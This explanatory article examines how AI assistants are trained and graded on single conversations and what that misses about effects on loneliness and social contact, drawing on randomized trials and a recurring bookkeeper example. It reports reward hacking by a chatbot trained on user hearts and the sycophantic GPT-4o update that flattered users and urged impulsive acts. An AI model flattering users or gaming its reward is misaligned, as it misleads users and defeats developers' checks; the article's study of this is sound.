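# Optimizing AI assistants for each conversation, and their effects on social life across a population

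## Judging an assistant by the conversation or by its effect on social life

Companies train and test AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly on single conversations, by judging whether a reply is accurate, safe and to the user's liking. A score from one reply or conversation, such as a user's rating or a safety check, is a per-conversation metric. Using an assistant for months may also change whom people ask for help, how often they see friends and how lonely they feel. These changes can't be seen in a single conversation, and since 2025 several research groups have published randomized trials that follow users for weeks to look for them.

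Suppose a bookkeeper in her first spring at a new firm asks an assistant for help forty times in one month. She asks, for example, why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, how firmly to word a reminder to a client who has not paid, and whether a hotel breakfast counts as a travel expense. Every answer is correct and safe, and she likes them all, so the month gets a perfect score on any per-conversation metric. Without the assistant, she would have asked the woman at the next desk or a friend from her old job, so she misses about two small contacts per working day.

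It is unclear whether she is worse off. Asking about expense forms is one way a newcomer gets to know an office, and after a year without such questions, nobody there may know her well enough to cover for her when her child is ill. But many of the forty exchanges would have lasted twenty seconds and led to nothing more, so losing them may have changed little. The assistant may even have saved her an hour a week, which she spends with her sister, and spared the woman at the next desk some interruptions.

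In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up assistants for two weeks. They describe two possible effects of practical use in general. An assistant may free time that people then spend with each other, or it may displace contact with people that would otherwise have happened. They cite earlier psychological research in which even trivial-seeming everyday exchanges contributed to belonging and happiness, which is the reason to think that forty of them could matter.

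The change in one bookkeeper's month is small, but if hundreds of millions of people make the same switch, the result may be a population-level effect, which is a change in an outcome across everyone an assistant affects, including people who never use one. The woman at the next desk is among those affected, since some of the forty lost contacts would have been with her.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

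More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and by early December the company was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. The actual number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

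Surveys avoid that problem, at the price of relying on what people remember and admit. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. They found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used one every day. ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant (a chatbot built for many tasks), reached 44% of adults. Character.AI, a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend or partner), reached 3%. Most people named practical purposes:

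| Purpose, February 2026 | Share of all US adults | Share of US chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Age makes a large difference in who gets emotional support from chatbots. One in five adults under 30 say they do, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

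Records of what people type show a similar pattern. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, according to figures Zhao and colleagues cite from that work. OpenAI reports that the three practical topics still led in 2026.

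*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults questioned before a trial had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Most of them (68%) had used a general-purpose assistant. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot at least occasionally to support their mental health or wellbeing.

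Both 1.9% and 33% can be right, because one is a share of messages and the other a share of people. Someone who sends fifty messages a week sends 2,600 in a year. If fifty of those, sent over two evenings, concern a break-up, relationships make up 1.9% of that person's messages, but the person still counts among the 33%. Regular use is much rarer: 8% of Kirk and colleagues' participants sought company or support from AI weekly and 4% daily. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap within one group of people. Four-fifths of their 625 participants had used AI for social purposes, but relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

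The categories can also obscure personal matters. A request for help wording an apology to a brother could easily be counted as writing. Peart and colleagues describe a student who asks for help with coursework and mentions, over a long conversation, that she is sleeping badly, eating little and missing classes. A count by topic could miss those problems too. The British sample matched the census, but it consisted of people who had signed up to talk to an AI for a study, so they may have been keener on AI than other people in Britain.

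The argument over 1.9% and 33% doesn't apply to the bookkeeper, though. Her forty questions are practical, like most use of assistants, and hardly anyone thinks of an assistant as company in that kind of use. If displacement happens there, the small share of emotional conversations is no reassurance. Practical use also tends to grow with time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

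Some questions to an assistant don't replace a question to a person, because the user would otherwise have talked to no one. In the Mental Health UK survey, 24% of people who used chatbots for their wellbeing gave discomfort about talking to friends or family as a reason, and 24% cited long waits for support.

Most chatbot users say chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people. When Gottfried and colleagues asked them, 72% gave this answer, 13% said chatbots help and 15% said they hurt. These answers are some evidence, because people know a good deal about their own friendships. But users have to compare their lives with what they would have been without chatbots, and they can't remember conversations that never took place. Researchers therefore prefer to measure people's social lives directly and make the comparison themselves.

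### Loneliness, isolation, integration and help-seeking

Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants. Social isolation means having little actual contact with other people, regardless of how one feels about it. A student living with housemates can still be lonely, while a retired man who is content to speak to two people a week is isolated but not lonely. Social integration is the wider idea of how far a person has a place among others, through contact, mutual help and a sense of belonging. Help-seeking is turning to another person, such as a friend or a professional, for advice, practical help or support. By this definition, asking a chatbot a question is not help-seeking, even if the answer is useful.

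The bookkeeper has asked for help forty fewer times. She is hardly more isolated, since she sits among colleagues all day and goes home to a family, and she may not feel any lonelier. But she is less a part of the office than she might have been, and she may notice only when she needs a favour. Someone who lives alone and chats with an assistant every evening could feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. A study that measured only loneliness would record this as an improvement. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 participants talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and measured both loneliness and social contact so that they could tell the two apart.

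Researchers usually measure feelings of loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1970s. Respondents rate how often each of twenty statements applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals range from 20 to 80. A short form, the ULS-8, keeps eight of the statements, including "I lack companionship". None of the eight contains the word "lonely", which many people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Researchers either add up the eight ratings, for a total between 8 and 32, or average them. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 2.22 at the start of the study, slightly above 2 (rarely).

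Researchers need a separate questionnaire to measure contact, and several studies use the Lubben-6, the six-question version of the Lubben Social Network Scale. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they feel close enough to call on for help. They answer the same three questions about friends. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), so the maximum total is 30, and practitioners commonly treat a total below 12 as a warning sign of isolation. Fang and colleagues' participants started with an average of 3.23 on the 0-to-5 scale, where a 3 means three or four people.

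The Lubben-6 would miss the bookkeeper's forty questions almost entirely, because it covers only relatives and friends, and the woman at the next desk is not yet a friend. Its response categories are also broad, so a person who goes from eight friends to five keeps the same score. Researchers can capture small contacts only by asking about them soon afterward, so Zhao and colleagues sent participants short surveys on most days about their social interactions and time spent socializing.

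### How a trial separates cause from correlation

Suppose a survey found that the office workers who consult assistants most are also the loneliest. This correlation could have several explanations. Assistants might be replacing contact with colleagues, lonely people might have nobody else to ask, or working from home might lead people to use assistants more and see others less. Kirk and colleagues' survey found a real correlation of this sort. Heavy AI users were eleven times more likely to have sought companionship or support from AI, but we can't tell from that figure which habit came first.

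In a randomized trial, researchers assign each participant to a treatment by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, age, working from home and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause, unless people dropped out of the groups for different reasons.

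A trial can measure an effect only relative to its control group, the group used for comparison. Fang and colleagues compared text with voice and personal topics with impersonal ones, but everyone in their study used a chatbot. As they note, a change shared by all participants could have come from the holidays or the season. Kirk and colleagues compared warmer versions of an AI with colder ones, so we can learn much more from their study about the effects of warmth than about the effects of having no AI.

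Researchers often report the size of a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread between people. This makes results on different questionnaires roughly comparable. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the ULS-8, the standard deviation among Fang and colleagues' participants was 0.77 points at the start, so an effect of d = 0.1 would be 0.077 points on the scale from 1 to 4. The average would shift by that much if about six people in ten changed one of their eight answers by one step. With d = 0.1, a person picked at random from the lonelier group would be lonelier than a person picked at random from the other group about 53 times in 100, against 50 with no effect. Zhao and colleagues report their results in a similar unit, the standard deviation at the start of the study.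 Kirk and colleagues mostly use points on scales from 0 to 100, which can't be compared directly with results in standard deviations.

Two groups always differ somewhat by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Researchers who measure twenty unrelated outcomes of a treatment that does nothing should therefore expect about one to be statistically significant, and they may mistake it for a real effect.

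Preregistration guards against it. Researchers file a plan naming their outcomes and analyses before the data come in, so readers can later check which results they predicted. Zhao and colleagues preregistered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state, so they had to report both results however they turned out. They describe their analysis of whether extra socializing explains the change in loneliness as exploratory, so it deserves less weight.

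## How assistants are trained and graded on single conversations

The measurements that shape an assistant take seconds, far less than the weeks needed for a trial of its social effects. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet, and trains it on sample answers until it responds to questions. The developer then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the replies people prefer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits RLHF with much of the warmth and reliability that users now expect.

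### Turning preferences into a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About forty contractors read prompts and ranked four to nine replies to each, from best to worst. Each ranking contains between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of replies. The team collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

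Nobody can rank every reply that a model writes during training, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the contractors' choices. This reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and puts out a number, $r(x,y)$. The gap between two replies' scores gives the probability that a person prefers the first to the second:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

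When two replies have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one. They choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. The scores are only a rough guide to any one person's preferences. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices with about 72% accuracy.

In the last step the assistant answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm searches for the assistant $\pi$ that maximizes

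$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible reply to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and replies, so the first term is the average score. The model before this stage is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. If $\beta$ is too small, the assistant can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates.

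A low $\beta$ also magnifies small preferences. Lambert derives the exact solution, in which the probability of each reply is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a blunt reply and a flattering one, and 55% of raters prefer the flattering one. Their scores then differ by about 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the exact solution makes the flattering reply $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the blunt one. Real training moves the model toward this solution but doesn't reach it.

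The formula leaves out anything that happens after the conversation. Prompts come from a ready-made collection, so, as Lambert points out, the assistant's reply does not affect the next prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' training program draws a random prompt, takes one reply, assigns a reward and ends the episode. In this setup, the bookkeeper's question about her spreadsheet is one episode, which ends with the assistant's answer. Developers can treat several turns as one longer episode, but that episode still ends with the conversation.

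Training has become more elaborate since 2022. Lambert describes developers who run many rounds of training, train specialist models for separate skills and then combine them into one. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so no human preference is needed. AI judges also do much of the comparing, sometimes using written grading criteria called rubrics. These changes affect who does the grading and how well, but graders still evaluate a reply or a finished task.

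Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to mark replies that were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that a rater could try to answer from the text alone, such as whether a reply contained violence or gave harmful advice.

### Checks before release and signals from users

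OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on new versions of ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI published the list after an update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that the model affirmed users' views and choices whether or not this was warranted. Staff first tested each new model on sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat. Experts then talked with it to get a sense of how it behaved. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

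Companies can also train directly on what users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and used it in training alongside a helpfulness model and a safety model that penalized harmful replies. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. Then they randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

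| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often put a heart on a farewell, so the most heavily optimized version began saying goodbye for no reason, for instance several times in a row to someone typing gibberish. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a quirk of the measure.

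Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so training on approval doesn't always produce an assistant that tries to keep people talking. Han and colleagues assigned users at random, as in a trial of social effects, but the outcome they report is hearts on messages, so their results can't show whether the cheerful version left anyone with more or less company.

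Retention, the share of users who are still active some time later, covers a longer period. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active on days 8 to 14 were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more. The researchers warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from replies than hearts are.

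### What the score leaves out

For a population-level effect we need a different quantity. Call it $W$:

$$W(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i(T;\,H_i,\,H_{-i})$$

$N$ is the number of people, including those who never use the assistant. $Y_i(T)$ is an outcome for person $i$ at a later time $T$, such as minutes of conversation with others per month, or a loneliness score reversed so that higher is better. $H_i$ is that person's history of use up to time $T$, and $H_{-i}$ is everyone else's. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on only one prompt and one reply.

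Suppose a company replaces an old version of its assistant with a new one that scores higher in every conversation. It follows that $W$ rises too if four conditions hold:

1. One person's use affects nobody else. Then $H_{-i}$ drops out of the formula, and people who don't use the assistant stay as they were.
2. Effects simply add up. Conversation $k$ changes person $i$'s outcome by an amount $v_{ik}$, whatever came before or after it, so $Y_i=b_i+\sum_k v_{ik}$, where $b_i$ stands for everything else in the person's life.
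3. The rest of the user's life stays the same. The new version leaves $b_i$ unchanged, and the user brings it the same questions as before.
4. The effect shows within the conversation. Whenever $r$ is higher, $v_{ik}$ is higher.

The change in $W$ is then

$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k\big(v_{ik}^{\text{new}}-v_{ik}^{\text{old}}\big)$$

and every term in the sum is positive. If only the average score rises, while some conversations get worse, the last condition has to be stricter. One point of score must then be worth the same amount of $Y$ in every conversation, or a few costly failures could outweigh many small improvements. When a condition fails, $W$ may still rise, but the score no longer guarantees it.

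All four conditions are close to true when the bookkeeper asks the assistant for a spreadsheet formula she would otherwise have looked up in a manual. They are much less plausible if she would otherwise have asked the woman at the next desk, because asking the assistant instead changes her life outside the assistant and her colleague's life too. The benefit of being known in the office also arrives months after she has rated the answer.

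Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example in which the combined effect of several conversations differs from the sum of their separate effects. A user repeatedly asks an assistant about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest, and each time hears that the other person is probably just busy. That answer is fine once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to mark it down.

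An invented example shows how $W$ can fall while every score rises. In an office of ten people, four use an assistant. The new version gives better answers, so each user asks it ten more questions a month and asks colleagues ten fewer. Each question to a colleague used to take three minutes of conversation, so each user loses 30 minutes of conversation a month, and the colleagues who would have answered lose another 30. For four users that makes 240 minutes, an average of 24 for each person in the office.

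Now suppose the better answers also save each user an hour a month, which the user spends talking with a colleague. Counting both people in the conversation, that adds 120 minutes a month per user, or an average of 48 per person in the office.

| | Old version | New version, saved hour spent alone | New version, saved hour spent with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of every answer | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
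| Questions to the assistant per user per month | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| $W$: minutes of talk per person per month | 600 | 576 | 624 |

The last two columns correspond to the two effects Zhao and colleagues describe, displaced contact and freed time. The scores are identical in both, so a developer who looks only at scores can't tell which effect is happening.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

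The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the formula, this would mean that the balance of scores combined in $r$ shifted toward immediate approval. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed.

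The new model did fine on OpenAI's test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this impression. Its research on emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the model based on the positive results, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

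OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results look good.

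Approval was a poor guide to quality in this episode, and a well-resourced company's ordinary checks missed the problem. But testers can see sycophancy in a single reply if they look for it, and OpenAI recognized the problem within three days of starting the release. No tester would see anything wrong with forty correct answers about expense forms, so a company that has learned to catch flattery may still not notice that its users talk to their colleagues less.

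The episode also doesn't show that raters in general reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three collections of human comparisons, using an AI grader to judge how strongly each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers and 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

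The averages obscure how raters responded to users' mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way, by 2.3 points. The result therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and under what instructions. A modest preference can also grow in training, as the example with $\beta$ showed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that users also prefer sycophantic models.

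Models can also be pushed toward agreement without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy or social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played those values down. In 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training.

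### What companies say they optimize

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that the product is useful. It had also changed how it uses feedback since the GPT-4o episode and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness.

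These aims rule out the crudest way of holding people's attention, but the bookkeeper would count as a success on all of them. She spends little time in the app, gets what she came for forty times a month and returns every working day. The company can't tell from its figures whether a return visit replaced a search through a manual or a chat with a colleague.

Social media companies have already made a similar change of target. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designers of recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos, first optimized for clicks and likes. When these diverged from users' longer-term interests, platforms moved to retention and sustained engagement. Those measures cover a longer period, but they still record what people do on the platform, and optimizing them often failed to reduce harms such as addiction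 and weaker relationships. At Meta, Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as signals they would like to optimize in future.

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, write that current methods still rely heavily on immediate judgments of individual replies. Their perspective article did not survey what each company does. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models don't publish full details of their training, so outsiders have little means of checking. A company could already give some weight to an outcome measured weeks later without anyone outside knowing.

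### The case for per-conversation metrics

Preference training made assistants much better. Contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to replies from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People who had contributed no training data liked InstructGPT's replies about as much as those who had. A developer who gave up preference training would need another method that produces equally good results.

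A preference is also easy to trace to its cause, because a rater's choice between two replies to the same prompt must have something to do with those replies. The bookkeeper's social life after a year, by contrast, depends on her manager, her health, her child and several hundred answers from an assistant. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, because the result arrives late and is noisy, and the training algorithm can't determine which replies contributed to it. Denton and colleagues want longer horizons but concede that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours.

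Single conversations can also be graded faster than effects on social life can be measured. Han and colleagues' reward model scored ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts the versions later received. A team with such a model can reject a bad version before any user sees it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1 on loneliness needs about 1,600 people in each group, or some 16,000 to compare ten versions. A company with a billion users can find that many volunteers, but it would have to follow them for weeks or months, and by then it might have replaced all ten versions.

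Using per-conversation metrics is also a way to respect what users say they want. The bookkeeper who asked for a formula could fairly find it intrusive if her assistant told her to ask the woman at the next desk instead, to improve her social integration. Anderson and colleagues take this objection seriously. They also take seriously the worry that companies would have to collect sensitive information about people's lives to measure long-term effects. Standards of a good life also differ between people and cultures, and it isn't obvious that an AI company should choose among them.

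This argument is strong for the user's own request, but a thumbs-up for a formula shows only that she liked the formula. Nobody asked her whether she would accept knowing her colleagues less well in exchange for quicker answers, and the woman at the next desk gave no rating.

Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that companies offer a mode optimized for long-term well-being to users who want it, and keep ordinary preference training for work such as coding and summarizing. That mode could suit someone who asks an assistant about a break-up and knows that comforting answers may not be the best ones. It would do little for the bookkeeper, because all her questions are ordinary work and she would have no particular reason to switch from the standard version.

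## Asking an assistant instead of another person

The bookkeeper may see more or less of other people, depending on how much time an assistant frees and how much contact it displaces. Zhao and colleagues point out that she can also lose contact when an assistant takes over a task that used to bring her together with other people, even if she has no question for anyone.

Suppose she saves $s$ minutes a month and spends a share $f$ of them with others, while $q$ questions that used to take $m$ minutes each no longer reach anyone. Her time with other people changes by

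$$\Delta = fs - qm$$

She saves an hour a week, or about 260 minutes a month. If each of her forty questions would have taken three minutes to ask a person, she loses 120 minutes of conversation and breaks even by spending 46% of the saved time with others. If each would have taken one minute, she breaks even at 15%. The formula counts a minute with her sister the same as a minute with the coworker at the next desk, though only the coworker can cover for her at work.

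Workers disagree about which effect to expect. In the interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), three participants imagined having more time to talk to colleagues once AI shared the work. Five others expected fewer exchanges because they would have fewer human colleagues, a possibility the formula leaves out.

Researchers can measure the combined effect of saved time and displaced conversations by having people give up assistants. These people should see less of others, and perhaps work longer, if the saved time matters more, but they should see more of others if the displacement matters more.

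### Two weeks without assistants

Zhao and colleagues tested this between May and July 2026 with a deactivation experiment, in which researchers randomly choose existing users to stop using a product for a time. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have an account at least a month old, browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 625 who took part, 306 gave up assistants for 14 days, and the 319 in the control group gave them up for one day.

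An extension in each participant's browser blocked 36 assistants and checked the participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The software could have missed someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had kept to the rules. Both groups answered five surveys, the first before the two weeks began and the last at their end. They also filled in the short daily questionnaires, which also asked about working time. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

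People who gave up assistants for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people than the control group did. The differences below are in units of the standard deviation at the start of the study.

| Outcome | Difference from control group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
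| In-person interactions (surveys) | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people met (daily questionnaires) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing (daily questionnaires) | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working (daily questionnaires) | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The difference in time spent socializing widened significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day (p < 0.001), which adds up to about 0.3 standard deviations over two weeks. The average difference over the two weeks was not significant, although the abstract states that time spent socializing rose significantly. The difference in the number of people met also widened. A widening difference is what one would expect if people need some days to work out whom to ask or call instead.

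Participants without assistants did not report longer working hours, which is evidence that assistants had not been giving them much free time. However, the data are compatible with an increase in working hours of about 0.1 standard deviations, and participants may have got less done in the same hours. The experiment found no significant effect on mood or broader measures of well-being.

At the end, the researchers asked the people who had abstained how their social interactions had changed, and used software to sort the answers by theme. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a change that was mixed or for the worse. Only 7.7% of answers (about 20 people) mentioned turning to other people when they would normally have used AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. More (18.8%) described seeking out company or staying longer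 in conversations, and 9.2% said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.

The last group is hard to explain by either pathway. The assistant had been taking up these people's time, as a video app might. Zhao and colleagues report that people who gave up social media in experiments also socialized more offline. If screen time explains much of the result, the bookkeeper, who asks short questions and gets back to work, might notice little difference. But people answering an open question report only what comes to mind, and few would think to mention that they had asked a colleague about a formula.

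Zhao and colleagues also explored whether extra contact could explain the fall in loneliness. Time spent socializing after one week accounted for a 0.025 standard deviation reduction in loneliness at the end of the study, and satisfaction with social interactions accounted for 0.054. These estimates come from separate models and may overlap. The researchers randomized only the use of AI, so something else, such as a better mood at work, could have made people both more sociable and less lonely.

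Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, while minutes of use per day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become part of people's routines over time. This is plausible and, if true, means that studies of new users miss some of the effect. But people who signed up early may also differ from later users in age, job or temperament, and the researchers could not randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT.

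### Doubts about the experiment

Participants knew that they were giving up AI, and someone who has just spent two weeks without it for a study may want to report that it did some good. The control group also abstained, for one day, which reduces this problem, but two weeks is a much bigger commitment. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had abstained for longer reported using AI much less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. The records are noisy and exclude other assistants, so both findings could be true. Participants may also have overstated how much they had changed, and they may have done the same when answering questions about loneliness.

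Of the 625 participants, 500 finished the two-week phase (86% of those giving up AI and 74% of the control group). The group giving up AI was offered a bonus of $80, and the control group $5.71. If contented, busy people were the most likely to leave the control group, the people who stayed in it would be lonelier than average, and giving up AI would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for dropout using what they knew about the people who left, but such adjustments can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

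The effect, about 0.10, is also only a third of the 0.30 difference that the sample was chosen to detect. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than the plan required, but a true effect of 0.10 would still reach statistical significance only about six times in ten. Any estimate below about 0.09 would not have been significant. Studies with this limited a chance of detecting an effect tend to overestimate it when they do find one, because only the larger estimates reach significance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19.

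The choice of analysis also matters with a p-value of 0.028. The researchers preregistered a comparison of loneliness at the start and the end, but the published analysis also uses all the surveys in between and adjusts for participants' demographics. Zhao and colleagues disclose both changes and report that a comparison at the end, weighted for dropout, gave effects of similar size in the same direction. Using more of the data is reasonable, but the researchers decided to do so after filing their plan.

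The participants were not typical of all users either. The study excluded anyone who would have wanted more than $40 a week to stop, and these people may rely on assistants most. An OpenAI grant covered part of the participants' compensation, though Zhao and colleagues had already decided to study ChatGPT, and they report that the company had no role in the research.

The experiment is still the most direct test of whether everyday use of assistants reduces contact with people, and the increases in contact make the fall in loneliness easier to believe. The direction of the effect seems more likely than not to be right, but its size could easily be half of what the study reports, and one two-week trial can't show what five years of use would do. Zhao and colleagues consider giving up assistants neither practical nor desirable, and don't recommend it.

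### Questions to colleagues

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, which followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into software for email, documents and video meetings. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, used logs from that software to see how the workers spent their time.

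Workers with Copilot cut their weekly email time by 1.3 hours, from an average of 11.7, while replying to about as many email conversations as before. Their uninterrupted working time rose by about 1.4 hours a week. The logs show no sign that the time saved changed how long they spent in video meetings. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), about nine in ten developers also reported no change in how often or how long they met.

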